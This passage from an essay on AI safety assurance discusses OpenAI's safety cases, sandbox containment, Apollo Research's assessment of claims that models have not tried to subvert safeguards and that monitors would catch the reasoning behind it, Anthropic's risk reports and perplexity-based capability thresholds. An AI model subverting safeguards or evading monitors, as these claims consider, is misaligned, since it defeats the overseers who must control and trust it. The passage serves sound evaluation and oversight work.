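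In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, and described several layers of protection with a safety review before each new stage. Littlewood and Rushby's formula doesn't apply to these layers unless one of them is plausibly perfect. Containment seems the best candidate, since engineers can specify what a sandbox must block, and proofs about system software are becoming easier to produce. But a production sandbox is much more complicated than the dispenser program, and OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

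Outside assessors are also examining evidence to complement OpenAI's safety cases. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months on four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting safeguards.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

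The descent lemma and the contraction theorem support none of these claims. Both hold no matter what the loss rewards, so someone has to examine the training data and the models' behaviour to check the claims.

Anthropic's current policy takes a similar approach. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, describes a flexible standard of "strong argument", with risk reports every three to six months that set out threats, evidence and safeguards. It does not list formal proof among the required elements either. The programmes that do give proof a central role, such as ARIA's, are still building their tools.

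OpenAI has since proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to cross a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is normally e raised to the average loss per token, so it falls whenever that loss falls. A theorem about how fast training lowers the loss might therefore help predict when a model will reach a threshold. But for the first threshold, OpenAI wants the safety criteria to focus on whether people can monitor the model, which the loss does not measure.
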